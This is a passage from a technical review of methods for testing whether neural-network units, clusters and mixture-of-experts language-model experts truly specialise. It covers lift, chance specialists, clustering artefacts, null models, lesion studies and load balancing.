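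Low purity therefore means only that the unit does not follow the labels in the table. This matters in language models, where researchers often try topics such as law or medicine first. In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) examined almost every expert in two small models, 2,041 in all. For each expert, they gave three commercial language models the ten tokens with the highest pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of the lift. The commercial models classed 44 to 54 per cent of the experts as syntactic, meaning that they handled things like punctuation, suffixes or function words, which a table of topics would have missed. They classed 18 to 37 per cent as semantic and the rest as mixed.

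If tokens are ranked by lift without a minimum count, the top of an expert's list can fill up with rare tokens that reached it by chance. These models had 256 experts per layer with four on for each token, so mean usage was 1/64. A token that occurs only once therefore has a lift of about 64 for each of the four experts that received it, which is the highest value possible for an expert with average usage.

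### Comparing with a baseline

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, looked for SAE latents that matched 510 groups of tokens in context, found by a separate clustering method. One group consisted of opening brackets after function names in algebra problems, as in "p(n)". They counted a latent as on if its activation at the chosen token was at least 0.1 and in about the top tenth of its activations on the surrounding 60 tokens. A latent matched a group if it was on for at least 80 per cent of up to 30 sampled examples. They found a match for 259 of the groups.

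The latent matched to the brackets was on in 93.3 per cent of bracket examples. Gordon and colleagues found that it was on in only 4.3 per cent of examples from 20 other groups chosen at random. This difference shows that the latent is selective, because a latent that was on nearly everywhere would have been on in most examples from both sets.

The 4.3 per cent figure leaves open what the latent is selective for. Twenty groups of up to 30 examples make at most 600, so the figure represents at most about 26 examples. These could be scattered across the groups, or nearly all could come from one group, such as brackets in multiple-choice questions. In the second case the latent would respond to brackets in general. A random baseline contains few inputs that closely resemble the feature, so a claim that the latent responds only to a narrow feature also needs a test on such inputs.

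To find language experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and three other models, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, took each expert's average usage on passages in a given language and subtracted a baseline, its average usage on general English text. Most experts had a difference near zero, while a few had large positive values. With the threshold at 0.3, an expert counted as multilingual if its usage in at least one language was more than 30 percentage points above its English baseline.

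This measure is a difference in usage rather than a ratio (lift), and the two can select different experts. An expert whose usage rises from 50 to 82 per cent passes the threshold with a ratio of only 1.6, while one that rises from 2 to 30 per cent fails with a ratio of 15. Using the difference excludes experts that are hardly ever on, whose ratios can be huge by chance. But it also misses experts for rare features within a language, because an expert that is on for fewer than 30 per cent of tokens can't pass.

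Bandarkar and colleagues also applied the method to mathematics and medicine. At thresholds of 0.3 or more, no multilingual expert in any of the four models was also a mathematics or medicine expert. They call this a very convincing display of modularity, but its strength as evidence depends on how many experts passed the threshold. If 20 mathematics experts and 50 multilingual experts were chosen at random from 3,000, the two sets would have no expert in common about 70 per cent of the time. Their experiments in switching experts on and off provide stronger evidence.

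### How chance produces specialists

Anyone who searches a large table for high values will find some. Suppose 1,000 units each come on for 20 inputs, drawn at random from ten equally common classes. No unit has any preference. On average a unit gets two inputs from each class, so six or more from one class means a lift of at least 3. The probability of this for a given class is

P(X ≥ 6) ≈ 0.011, where X is binomial with n = 20 and p = 0.1

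Each unit could appear to favour any of the ten classes by chance, so the probability that it appears to favour at least one by a factor of three or more is about 0.11. That amounts to about 110 of the 1,000 units. About four will have at least eight of their 20 inputs from one class, and a paper that showed only those four would look persuasive.

The simplest way to reduce chance matches is to collect more data per unit. With 200 inputs each, a unit would need 60 from one class to reach a lift of 3, and essentially none of the 1,000 units would do so by chance. But the inputs must be independent. Neighbouring frames of speech often belong to the same sound, and neighbouring tokens to the same document, so 200 inputs from three documents may provide little more evidence than three independent inputs.

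To test matches on *held-out data*, the researcher finds each unit's favourite class on one part of the data and measures the lift on another. The average lift of the 110 false specialists would fall back to 1. With 20 fresh inputs each, only about one of them would reach 3 again for the same class. The split should keep whole documents or recordings together, for the reason just given.

*Correction for many comparisons* sets a stricter threshold for each match instead. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate, say 5 per cent, by the number of pairs of unit and class. With the example's 10,000 pairs, a match must have a probability below 0.000005 under chance. A unit would then need 11 of its 20 inputs from one class, a lift of 5.5. The Holm–Bonferroni method starts from the same threshold and relaxes it slightly after each result that passes. Ternovtsii and Bilak used this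 method to compare the coherence of experts under two kinds of router. All three judges gave the experts under one kind slightly higher average scores, but none of the overall differences was significant.

Strong effects easily survive such corrections. Gordon and colleagues searched 32,768 latents in each of three layers for each of 510 groups, or about 50 million pairs. If each latent were on at random 10 per cent of the time, the expected number of false matches in the whole search, counting a match as a latent that is on in 24 of 30 examples, would be less than one billionth.

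Mutual information needs a *bias correction*, because random variation in the cells always looks like some association. For m units, c classes and N observations, the expected excess when there is no association is approximately

(m − 1)(c − 1) / 2N nats

In the example, N is 20,000 and the formula gives 0.22 nats, or 0.32 bits. The exact figure is about 0.37 bits, because the formula is less accurate when cells hold only two inputs on average. The classes have an entropy of 3.32 bits, so units with no preferences would appear to remove 11 per cent of the uncertainty about the class. Researchers can also estimate the excess by shuffling the labels many times and averaging the mutual information across shuffles, then subtract that average from the original value.

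For 500 speech units, 40 phonemes and a million independent frames, the formula gives a negligible bias of 0.01 nats. Bias is a greater concern in tables of individual tokens. Ternovtsii and Bilak report a normalised mutual information of about 0.51 between tokens and experts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and 256 experts, each layer's table has 8.2 million cells, and most would be empty or nearly empty unless the text were very long. Some of the 0.51 may therefore be bias, although it would affect both of the routers they compared about equally.

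### Reading only the strongest activations

Many researchers collect the inputs on which a unit's activation is highest and look for something they share, without using the table. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how this method can go wrong in BERT, a language model from 2018.

Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, those that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer asked about the meaning of songs, which suggested that the neuron responds to song titles. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most strongly to those that began with a date and described a historical event. Among sentences from novels, it responded most strongly to those about people taking out objects such as a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

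To test whether this neuron was unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed two annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them whether the sentences were top activations or chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons and only 14 per cent of the random sets, so the patterns were mostly real properties of the sentences. But each neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. The annotators also judged sets for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of all the neurons. Both found a pattern in 82 per cent of those, so by this test neurons were no more meaningful than random directions.

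Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to annotator error but mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences with similar meanings have similar activation patterns, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and to have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the group furthest along a given direction differs between datasets. The experiment is small, covering 25 neurons and 33 random directions in one model.

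"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" recommends testing every interpretation on several datasets. It also helps to look beyond the ten sentences that activate a neuron most. Those ten are 0.006 per cent of the Quora questions, and a pattern they all share may be rare among the thousands of sentences that activate the neuron somewhat less. Sampling sentences from the whole range of activations, and labelling them without seeing the activations, gives an estimate of P(class | unit) that the top ten alone can't provide.

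## When do clusters of activations correspond to real groups?

A table of classes and units can show only the features that someone thought to label. Clustering groups activations without using labels, and the researcher names the groups afterwards. But most clustering algorithms return groups whether or not the data contain any.

### Clustering inputs and clustering units

Suppose we record the activations of one layer in a matrix, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Clustering the rows groups inputs that produce similar activation patterns, while clustering the columns groups units that respond to much the same inputs.

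A cluster of rows is evidence that the layer as a whole responds to those inputs in a similar way, but not evidence about any single unit. Rotating all the activation patterns together replaces every unit with a weighted sum of all the units but leaves the distances between inputs unchanged. The clusters of rows would therefore stay the same, even if every new unit responded a little to every kind of input.

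Clusters of columns are more directly relevant to specialisation, because they would mean that several units share a response profile that other units lack. But they can only show that those units are selective. Ablation is needed to show whether the network depends on them.

### From activations to clusters

In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) clustered inputs to find out what image classifiers had learned. Their method is a useful example because they explain their choice at each step.

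The first step is to build the activation matrix. In the layers studied, a unit often produces a grid of values, one for each location in the image. This grid was usually replaced with its mean, so that an animal at the top of a picture and one at the bottom would count as alike.

The next step is to normalise the activations. If one unit ranges from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 1, the first contributes about 100 times as much to squared distances. Bäuerle and colleagues therefore divided each unit's activations by its largest absolute value over the dataset. This puts the units on a common scale and keeps zero at zero, which matters because zero usually means that a feature is absent. They then measured the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between activation patterns. Cosine distance, a common alternative, compares the directions of two patterns and ignores their size.

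The clustering algorithm comes last. k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, finds the centres by moving each one to the mean of its points and reassigning the points until nothing changes. The researcher has to choose k, often by using the *silhouette score*. For each point, let a be its mean distance to the other points in its own cluster and b its mean distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's silhouette is

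s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A point's silhouette value, s, is near 1 if the point is deep inside a compact, isolated cluster, 0 if it is on a boundary between clusters, and negative if it is closer to another cluster than to its own. To choose the number of clusters, k, researchers average s over all points and pick the k with the highest average.

Bäuerle and colleagues rejected k-means because it needs the number of clusters in advance, and nobody knows how many concepts a layer has learned. They used HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions separated by sparse ones. It links points within some distance of each other, then shrinks that distance step by step so the groups split. It normally keeps the groups that survive over a wide range of distances and marks the remaining points as noise. Bäuerle and colleagues instead kept the smallest groups, those that don't split any further, with a minimum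 size of five, because larger groups were hard to interpret by eye.

### Clusters from an even line

Points spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 contain no groups, since no stretch of the line is denser than any other. With k = 2, k-means still splits the line at 0.5 and puts the centres at 0.25 and 0.75. The variance of evenly spread points is the squared length of the interval divided by 12, so the split reduces the variance by 75 per cent, from 1/12 for the whole line to 1/48 within each half.

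The silhouette looks good too. For a point x in the left half, the mean distance to its own cluster is a = x² + (0.5 − x)², and the mean distance to the other cluster is b = 0.75 − x. Averaging 1 − a/b over the half gives

1.5 − ²/₁ × 0.625 × ln 3 + 0.5 ≈ 0.63

which simplifies to 2 − 1.25 ln 3. A common rule of thumb takes an average above 0.5 as a sign of reasonable structure, so this line would pass. Larger values of k also pass.

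| k | Variance removed | Mean silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 89% | 0.59 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.57 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.54 |

A researcher who picked the k with the highest silhouette would report two clusters. This method cannot produce a result of one cluster, because b is undefined with only one, so a result of two is the most suspect. For comparison, two real clumps, each 0.1 wide and centred at 0.25 and 0.75, would score about 0.93.

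HDBSCAN would not split a perfectly even line of points, but real samples have dense and sparse patches by chance. With a minimum cluster size of five, it can report many small clusters in a random sample from an even line, and more as the sample grows. Bäuerle and colleagues found that the number of clusters generally rose with the number of images. They attribute this to finer distinctions becoming visible, which is plausible, but chance clumps would produce the same trend. Some clusters still look dependable, such as the red trucks, which formed a cluster in both the training and test images.

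In one network trained on handwritten digits, first-layer activations formed separate clusters for 1s that leaned left, stood straight and leaned right. People write 1s at every angle in between, so the three clusters may be parts of a continuum, perhaps its densest stretches, rather than separate groups.

Eight machine-learning practitioners mostly agreed on what to call the clusters they were shown. Their agreement shows that the clusters are coherent, but not that they are separate groups, because any set of close neighbours tends to have something in common, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found with BERT's sentences. A cluster can still reveal a possible problem with a classifier even if it isn't a separate group. One cluster contained people holding fish, which led Bäuerle and colleagues to notice that almost all the training photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, showed someone holding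 one. The classifier may have learned to recognise the person rather than the fish.

### What t-SNE and UMAP distort

Many papers instead show clusters on a two-dimensional map, as Bamba and colleagues did with t-SNE. This method converts the distances between points into probabilities that they are neighbours, then arranges the map to match those probabilities. It adjusts its scale around each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called perplexity.

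This adjustment expands dense regions and shrinks sparse ones, so the size of a clump on the map is a poor guide to how spread out the original points were. Gaps between clumps are also unreliable, because the method mainly preserves close neighbours. With a low perplexity, t-SNE can split random data into clumps that look like real groups. UMAP starts from a similar network of nearest neighbours and has much the same weaknesses. Both methods usually show well-separated groups as separate clumps, but they can also produce separate clumps when the data has no such groups.

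Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, clustered units using UMAP and HDBSCAN. They studied POYO+, a model that uses recordings of a mouse's visual cortex to predict what the mouse was seeing, and added an SAE with 192 latents. The mice had watched stripes drifting in one of eight directions at one of five frequencies. Freeman and colleagues mapped each latent's activation across the 40 combinations. One cluster of 14 latents responded almost only to stripes drifting at 270 degrees, whereas a cluster of 18 units from the model without the SAE responded much more broadly.

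HDBSCAN looks for differences in density, which UMAP distorts, so the boundaries of these clusters are uncertain. A comparison that needs no clustering gives firmer evidence that the SAE latents are more selective than units without the SAE. The median latent responded strongly to 40 per cent of the combinations, and the median unit without the SAE to 90 per cent. But a latent that responded to only one direction would cover at most 5 of the 40 combinations, or 12.5 per cent, so the typical latent is much less selective than the cluster of 14 suggests.

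*Mixture of Tunable Experts* (Dahlke, Klagges and colleagues, 2025) describes using t-SNE to cluster inputs to DeepSeek-R1, a language model with 58 mixture-of-experts layers of 256 routed experts each. Dahlke and colleagues asked the model 756 questions of the form "What happened" plus a time and a place, and recorded how often each expert was active for each question. One group stood clearly apart on the t-SNE map, and it contained questions about certain places and events in China, which the model refused to answer. They describe the other clusters as less distinct.

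The model also refused questions outside the separate group, including some about recent events at the Berlin Wall and some about Beijing and Shanghai in the 1980s and 1990s. The groups seem to follow time and place at least as closely as refusal. This would be expected even if no experts specialised in refusal, because questions that share words activate many of the same experts. Dahlke and colleagues used the map to form a hypothesis, which they then tested by switching experts off.

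### How preparation can create clusters

Normalisation can create clusters in data that has no separate groups. Suppose each activation pattern is a single number, and the patterns are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Some analyses scale every pattern to length 1 before measuring distance. Here, that turns every negative number into −1 and every positive number into 1, producing two perfect clusters with a silhouette score of 1. The effect is weaker with many units, but scaling can still give patterns that are almost entirely noise the same length as the others.

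If activations are not scaled before clustering, their size can dominate the result. A loud and a quiet recording of the same word may produce activations that point in the same direction but are far apart in Euclidean distance, so the clusters may separate loud recordings from quiet ones. Similarly, if a researcher sums expert usage over a prompt without dividing by the prompt's length, the clusters may separate long prompts from short ones. DeepSeek-R1 routes each token to eight experts in each of 58 layers, so each extra token adds 464 to the total.

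Token position also commonly produces clusters. In many language models, the first token of a text has far larger activations than the rest, whatever the token is. Clustering may therefore group first tokens together, and if all the texts in one class begin with the same heading, that group may look like a cluster for the class. To check for such effects, researchers can colour the map by position, length and total activation before colouring it by the feature of interest.

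### Comparing clusters with data that contain none

A null model for clustering is a dataset that resembles the real one but has no groups. The *gap statistic* uses points spread evenly over the same range as the data. Let W(k) be the sum of squared distances from points to their cluster centres. Then

Gap(k) = (average of log W(k) over the even datasets) − log W(k) for the real data

The researcher chooses the smallest k whose gap is at least the gap for k + 1 minus a margin for sampling error. For the even line, the real and comparison data are alike, so the gap is about zero for every k and the rule usually gives one cluster, which is correct.

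Another way to build a null model is to shuffle each unit's activations across inputs, independently of the other units. This keeps the distribution of each unit but destroys the relations between units. However, units can be related without their activations forming groups. Suppose two units both measure the brightness of an image, so that the points lie evenly along a diagonal. k-means with k = 2 removes 75 per cent of the variance from these points, but only 37.5 per cent after shuffling, when the points fill a square. The real data therefore appear more clustered than the null model, although they contain no groups.

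Random data from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same covariance avoid this mistake, because they keep the correlations between units. But points spread evenly along a line would still score higher than this null model, even though they form no separate groups. With k = 2, k-means removes 75 per cent of their variance, compared with 2/π (about 64 per cent) for a Gaussian along a line. Activations that pass through a ReLU are even less like a Gaussian, since many of them are exactly zero. Scoring higher than one null model shows only that the data differ from it in some way, so it makes sense to use several.

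Researchers also check *stability* by repeating the analysis with another random seed or another sample. They often measure agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on whether two clusterings put the same pairs of points together. The index is 1 when the clusterings are identical and averages 0 when they are random. Unstable clusters are poor evidence of groups, but stable ones may be no better. Points spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 have no groups, yet k-means with k = 2 splits them near 0.5 every time, so the index is close to 1. If the points are spread evenly over a disc, any cut through the centre is equally good, and the index between cuts at random angles averages only about a third.

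In *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025) show how training can affect stability. They studied networks that predict how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to images. These networks have a separate list of weights for each neuron, and earlier attempts to cluster the lists had found no well-separated groups. They added a training penalty that pulls the lists towards shared centres. This increased agreement between seeds, and the networks predicted responses about as well as before.

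The researchers expected the penalty to improve prediction, structure or agreement if distinct types of neuron exist. But the penalty directly encourages clustering, so better agreement is weak evidence for types. Agreement improved both for the retina, where distinct types are well established, and for the visual cortex, where their existence is unclear, so the improvement doesn't establish that the cortex has distinct types.

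### Do neurons in the brain fall into groups?

Neuroscientists have argued about this question for much longer. Many neurons have *mixed selectivity*, meaning they respond to several aspects of a task. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues distinguish two forms in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*. In the categorical form, neurons fall into groups that respond to the same mixture of aspects, while in the category-free form the mixture varies from neuron to neuron without forming groups.

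The PAIRS test (projection angle index of response similarity) was designed to tell these forms apart. It describes each neuron by a vector of its responses to the task variables and measures the angle to its nearest neighbours. It then makes the same measurement on random vectors:

PAIRS = (typical angle for random vectors − typical angle for neurons) / typical angle for random vectors

A PAIRS value near 0 means that the neurons are no more clustered than expected by chance. If 100 neurons have two-dimensional vectors with random directions, the nearest neighbour is on average 1.8 degrees away. If the neurons form two groups of 50, each spread over 20 degrees, the average is about 0.2 degrees and PAIRS is about 0.89. The random vectors need the same covariance as the real ones. Otherwise, a variable that strongly affects every neuron would pull the real directions together, and they would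 look like a group.

Posani, Wang and colleagues, in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, examined this question in more than 14,000 units, most of them probably single neurons, from 43 regions of the mouse cortex. The mice turned a wheel to centre an image on a screen and earn a reward, according to The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*. Within a region, the response profiles formed no clear groups, except in the primary sensory areas. Clusters emerged when the researchers compared neurons across regions.

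An analysis that pools neurons from different locations could find groups that reflect location rather than distinct types within any one place. Similarly, researchers who pool units from several layers of an artificial network could mistake differences between layers for different types of unit.

Posani and colleagues also found that, despite the lack of groups, a simple linear readout of the neurons' joint activity could separate the task conditions almost as well as possible in every region. The activity of a population can therefore distinguish many things even if no neurons specialise in them. The work has since appeared in *Nature* under a revised title, according to Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute (2026).

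Some brain regions may be exceptions. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* analysed nine pools of 139 to 536 neuronal responses from monkeys choosing between juices, and concluded that they were categorical. Part of its evidence is that almost no silhouettes were negative, which is weak evidence because the even line has no negative silhouettes either. The paper also examined the shape of the silhouette plots and the agreement between clusterings, after first trying the procedure on synthetic data.

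### Testing clusters of units by removing them

In an artificial network, researchers can also remove a cluster. In 2019, neuroscientists at New York University, Columbia and Stanford did this with recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at each time step. Each network had 256 recurrent units and learned 20 tasks taken from experiments on animals. The tasks included responding towards or away from a stimulus, remembering a stimulus, choosing the stronger of two, and judging whether two matched.

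The group measured how much each unit's activation varied with the stimulus during each task. For unit i and task A, with r(j,t) as its activation at time t under stimulus condition j, this *task variance* is

TVᵢ(A) = average over j and t of [rᵢ(j,t) − average over j of rᵢ(j,t)]²

Each unit had a profile of 20 numbers, which the researchers divided by the largest of the 20. They left out units that hardly varied in any task, since this normalisation would have magnified their tiny differences. They ran k-means with every k from 2 to 30 and chose the k with the highest silhouette score. In the network they examined most closely, this gave about 15 clusters.

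*Lesioning* a cluster means setting all the outgoing weights of its units to zero. This test showed that one cluster was specialised for tasks that required a response away from the stimulus. Two others were specialised for decisions based on one or the other of the network's two input channels.

The clearest result came from a closer analysis of two tasks in which the network received stimuli in both channels and had to use one and ignore the other. When the researchers lesioned the units that were active mainly in the first task, the network could no longer do that task but could still do the others. Lesioning the units that were equally active in both tasks impaired every decision task. The tasks unaffected by the first lesion serve as a control. General damage to the network would have impaired them too, so the result is evidence of functional specialisation.

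The group also rotated the activations at random, as in the thought experiment about rows and columns. This clearly changed the distribution of unit preferences between pairs of tasks, so the original pattern depended on the individual units and not just on the layer's overall geometry.

However, the networks did not need clusters to succeed. The group trained 256 networks with different settings, and those that learned all 20 tasks had between 2 and 30 clusters. The activation function affected this number most. More than 80 per cent of networks with ReLU or a smooth version of it had over five clusters, while about 80 per cent of those with functions that level off at high values had two. Those networks may have had no clusters, because two is the smallest number the procedure could return and the number it returns for points spread evenly along a line.

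The order of training also mattered. The group trained some networks on one task after another, using a method that protects weights important for earlier tasks. In these networks, far more units took part in both of the tasks that had a channel to ignore. Recordings from monkeys doing similar tasks looked more like these networks than like the ones with clear groups of units.

Later lesion experiments found similar effects. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, lesioning one cluster impaired only tasks with a delayed response, which suggests that units can specialise in a step that several tasks share. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* also tested each cluster with the others inactive, and found that its role in a task could differ greatly between input channels.

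### Comparing clusters with random groups of units

Removing any large group of units may do harm, so the damage from removing a cluster needs a baseline. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) clustered the neurons of image classifiers in two ways, by the strength of the weights between them and by the correlation of their activations. They then compared each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

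They then ranked each cluster against its random groups by how much accuracy fell when it was removed. A cluster has a one in 20 chance of doing more damage than all 19 random groups by luck, so a single ranking is weak evidence. Hod and colleagues combined the ranks for a whole network into a *Fisher statistic*, the average of −log p, where p is small for clusters that do more damage than most random groups. Its expected value by chance alone is 0.98. They also calculated an effect measure, the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is the result for a cluster and μ is the mean for its random groups. It is 1 when clusters and random groups give the same results.

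The table gives their results for clusters based on weights across the whole network. The last column shows the effect measure for the difference between the most and least damaged classes. This difference should be large if clusters specialise by class.

| Network and images | Damage: Fisher statistic | Damage: effect measure | Difference between classes: effect measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
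| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The Fisher statistic for damage is above chance in all five rows, but the effect measure is below 1 in three of them. Both can be true because the Fisher statistic gives extra weight to the highest-ranking clusters. Each network had more clusters that did a lot of damage than chance would produce, but in three networks the average cluster did less damage than a random group.

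The clusters did not specialise by class. In all 20 combinations of network and clustering method, the effect measure for the difference between classes was below 1, meaning that the damage varied less across classes for clusters than for random groups. In some networks this could be because the clusters did less damage overall, but in VGG-16 they did more damage than random groups and still spread it more evenly across classes.

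Hod and colleagues found better evidence of coherence when they generated an image to activate each cluster as strongly as possible. A single image could usually excite a cluster more than a random group. For clusters based on correlated activations, this is partly circular, since neurons that tend to be active together should be easier to excite together. Clusters based on weights avoid this problem because they were found without using activations. In VGG-16, these clusters could also be excited more than random groups, by roughly 10 to 15 per cent. Hod and colleagues recommend using the method to screen for groups worth studying, since it does not identify what any group does.

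## Do experts in language models specialise by subject?

Developers of mixture-of-experts language models have often hoped that one expert would learn medicine, another law and a third computer code. Since 2024, several groups have checked this by comparing the experts' usage on text from different subjects, and they have reached different answers. Their evidence is mostly about selectivity. The answers depend heavily on how the developers balanced the router in training and on which tokens the researchers looked at.

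### Mixtral and its successors

Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, has eight experts per layer and runs two of them on each token. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) compares how often each expert is used on different parts of the Pile, a large collection of text that includes scientific papers, medical abstracts and program code. The developers were surprised to find no obvious pattern by topic in the three layers they charted. Only a set of mathematics problems had a slightly different distribution of experts. They also noticed that neighbouring tokens often went to the same experts. Some repetition would occur by chance, since two random pairs drawn from eight experts overlap 46 per cent of the time.

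*OLMoE* (2024) describes an open model, OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 64 experts per layer and uses eight of them for each token. The paper defines separate measures for specialisation by domain and by vocabulary. The distinction matters because subjects have their own words, so an expert that responds only to "plaintiff" and "defendant" would look like an expert on law. The paper also found that after 40 per cent of training, up to about 80 per cent of the router's choices already matched those of the finished model, compared with 12.5 per cent for random routing.

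Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, cite the OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 reports as finding that text from different domains activated markedly different sets of experts. They also describe a test in which DeepSeek removed the top experts and took greater damage as a sign that the experts were less redundant. They regard Mixtral as an exception and suspect *sparse upcycling*, a shortcut in which all the experts start as copies of part of an ordinary trained network.

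### Balancing over too little text

Load balancing offers another explanation for Mixtral's result, and Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, tested it by training models. The usual balancing loss for N experts is

L = N Σ fᵢPᵢ

where fᵢ is the share of selections that go to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. When usage is even, L is 1.

Suppose a layer has four experts, the router picks one per token with near certainty, and the training text is half code and half law. A router that divides code between experts 1 and 2 and law between experts 3 and 4 uses all four equally. On a batch with equal amounts of both subjects, the load-balancing loss is 4 × 4 × ¼ × ¼ = 1, its minimum. On a batch of code alone, two experts each have a share of ½ and the others have none, so the loss is 4 × 2 × ½ × ½ = 2. The router can bring the loss back to 1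 only by spreading code evenly over all four experts. If it does the same for law, the mutual information between subject and expert is zero. The router can still divide tokens by kind of word, because a batch of code contains many kinds.

This often happens by accident in large training runs. Developers split each batch of hundreds of sequences among many processors, and most open training software computes the balancing loss separately on each processor's share. That share may be only a few sequences, often from one domain. Qiu and colleagues instead pooled the usage counts across processors before computing the loss.

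In a model with 3.4 billion parameters, balancing over 512 sequences instead of four raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from 41.6 to 43.5 per cent. It also lowered perplexity (here a measure of how badly the model predicts text, not the perplexity of a usage histogram) from 8.17 to 8.04. With balancing over four sequences, most experts had the same usage on English literature, and none exceeded 15 per cent on code or mathematics. With balancing over 512, many exceeded 20 per cent on mathematics.

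The wide scope includes more tokens as well as more varied ones, so Qiu and colleagues ran a third version to separate the two effects. They balanced over a random sample of tokens from the whole batch, no larger than the set used in the narrow version. Perplexity was again 8.04, so the gain came from the variety of the text. This check measured prediction and benchmark scores, though, not expert usage by subject.

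The compared models differ only in their balancing, so the experiment shows that the balancing rule used in training can determine whether experts specialise by subject. Qiu and colleagues think this partly explains Mixtral's result. It would if Mistral balanced over small batches.

Nobody knows the best way to divide ordinary text among experts, so Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) built a case with known domains in *MoE Routing Testbed*. They trained small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. Each model had a single layer with 32 experts and used four per token, so each of the eight languages could have four experts to itself. For comparison, they built a reference router that reserves four experts for each language.

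The reference router worked best when it controlled only about half the tokens, the ones whose language a classifier could identify most confidently. The other half included digits, punctuation and names, and the model predicted text better when it could route these freely. A strict division by domain, with every token sent to its language's experts, gave worse results than letting the model learn all its routing, even though the eight languages look nothing alike.

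Falke and colleagues then trained 98 models with different kinds of balancing. They scored each by the average purity of its experts, counting only the language-specific tokens, and by *utilisation*, which for E experts with token shares fᵢ is

U = Σ min(fᵢ, 1/E)

Utilisation is 1 when experts are used evenly and falls when some receive less than their share. With balancing over one sequence at a time, weaker balancing raised purity only by leaving experts underused. With balancing over 64 sequences, purity and utilisation could both be high, and the models predicted held-out text better. The four balancing methods gave similar results when balancing covered many sequences.

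The eight languages are an easy case because a single token in Thai script is enough to identify its domain. The test therefore can't distinguish experts that divide text by language from experts that divide it by vocabulary. Law and medicine share most of their words, so a router would need context to separate them. Falke and colleagues also trained models of 9.6 billion parameters on an ordinary mix of data. Widening the scope from four to 64 sequences lowered the prediction error at the same utilisation, with the largest gains on specialised text such as mathematics. They plausibly attribute the improvement to better specialisation, but they inferred this from the loss, because purity can't be computed on a mix with no known domains.

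### The Standing Committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that a small group of experts does most of the work on every subject. They call this group the *Standing Committee*. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains and ran the questions through OLMoE-1B-7B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each question x, they recorded the probability G(x)ᵢ that the router gave to expert i at the last token. The expert's *contribution index* for a domain is the average of this probability over the domain's questions:

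cᵢ = average of G(x)ᵢ over the questions in the domain

Unlike usage, the index reflects how strongly the router prefers an expert. For each domain, Wang, Xu and colleagues took the experts with the highest index, as many as the model runs per token, and compared these sets between pairs of domains. They measured the overlap by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. It averaged 0.874 for OLMoE and 0.867 for each of the other two models. Two sets of eight that share seven experts have a similarity of 7/9, or 0.78, so domains in OLMoE typically shared seven or all eight of their top experts. Random sets of eight from 64 would share one expert on average, which gives a similarity of about 0.07.

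An expert was a candidate for a layer's committee if it was among the top experts in more than 80 per cent of the domains. Wang, Xu and colleagues kept the candidates that best combined a high average rank with low variance across domains. The committees had one to five members and received up to 70.5 per cent of the routing weight.

Before forming committees, they computed each domain's mean silhouette from the router probabilities of its questions, using cosine distance, and kept only domains with a high enough score. This filter could bias the result by removing domains whose questions use varied experts, which are the least likely to have consistently top-ranked experts. However, it seems to have removed few domains or none. The average ranks reported for one-member committees are all multiples of one ninth (1.22, 1.78 and 2.56, for example), as they would be if all nine domains counted.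 In the domains that passed, questions had more similar routing to each other than to questions from other domains. Subject therefore affected the routing, but mostly by changing the weights of the top experts and seldom by replacing them.

The choice of token is a more serious problem. MMLU prompts usually end with the same word, "Answer:". If these prompts did too, the study compared the experts chosen for one word in one position, and their similarity across subjects is unsurprising. In OLMoE's first layer, where routing depends largely on the token itself, one expert ranked first in all nine domains and received 21.5 per cent of the weight. Load balancing makes it unlikely that one of 64 experts would receive that much weight across general text, but one could easily receive it for a particular token.

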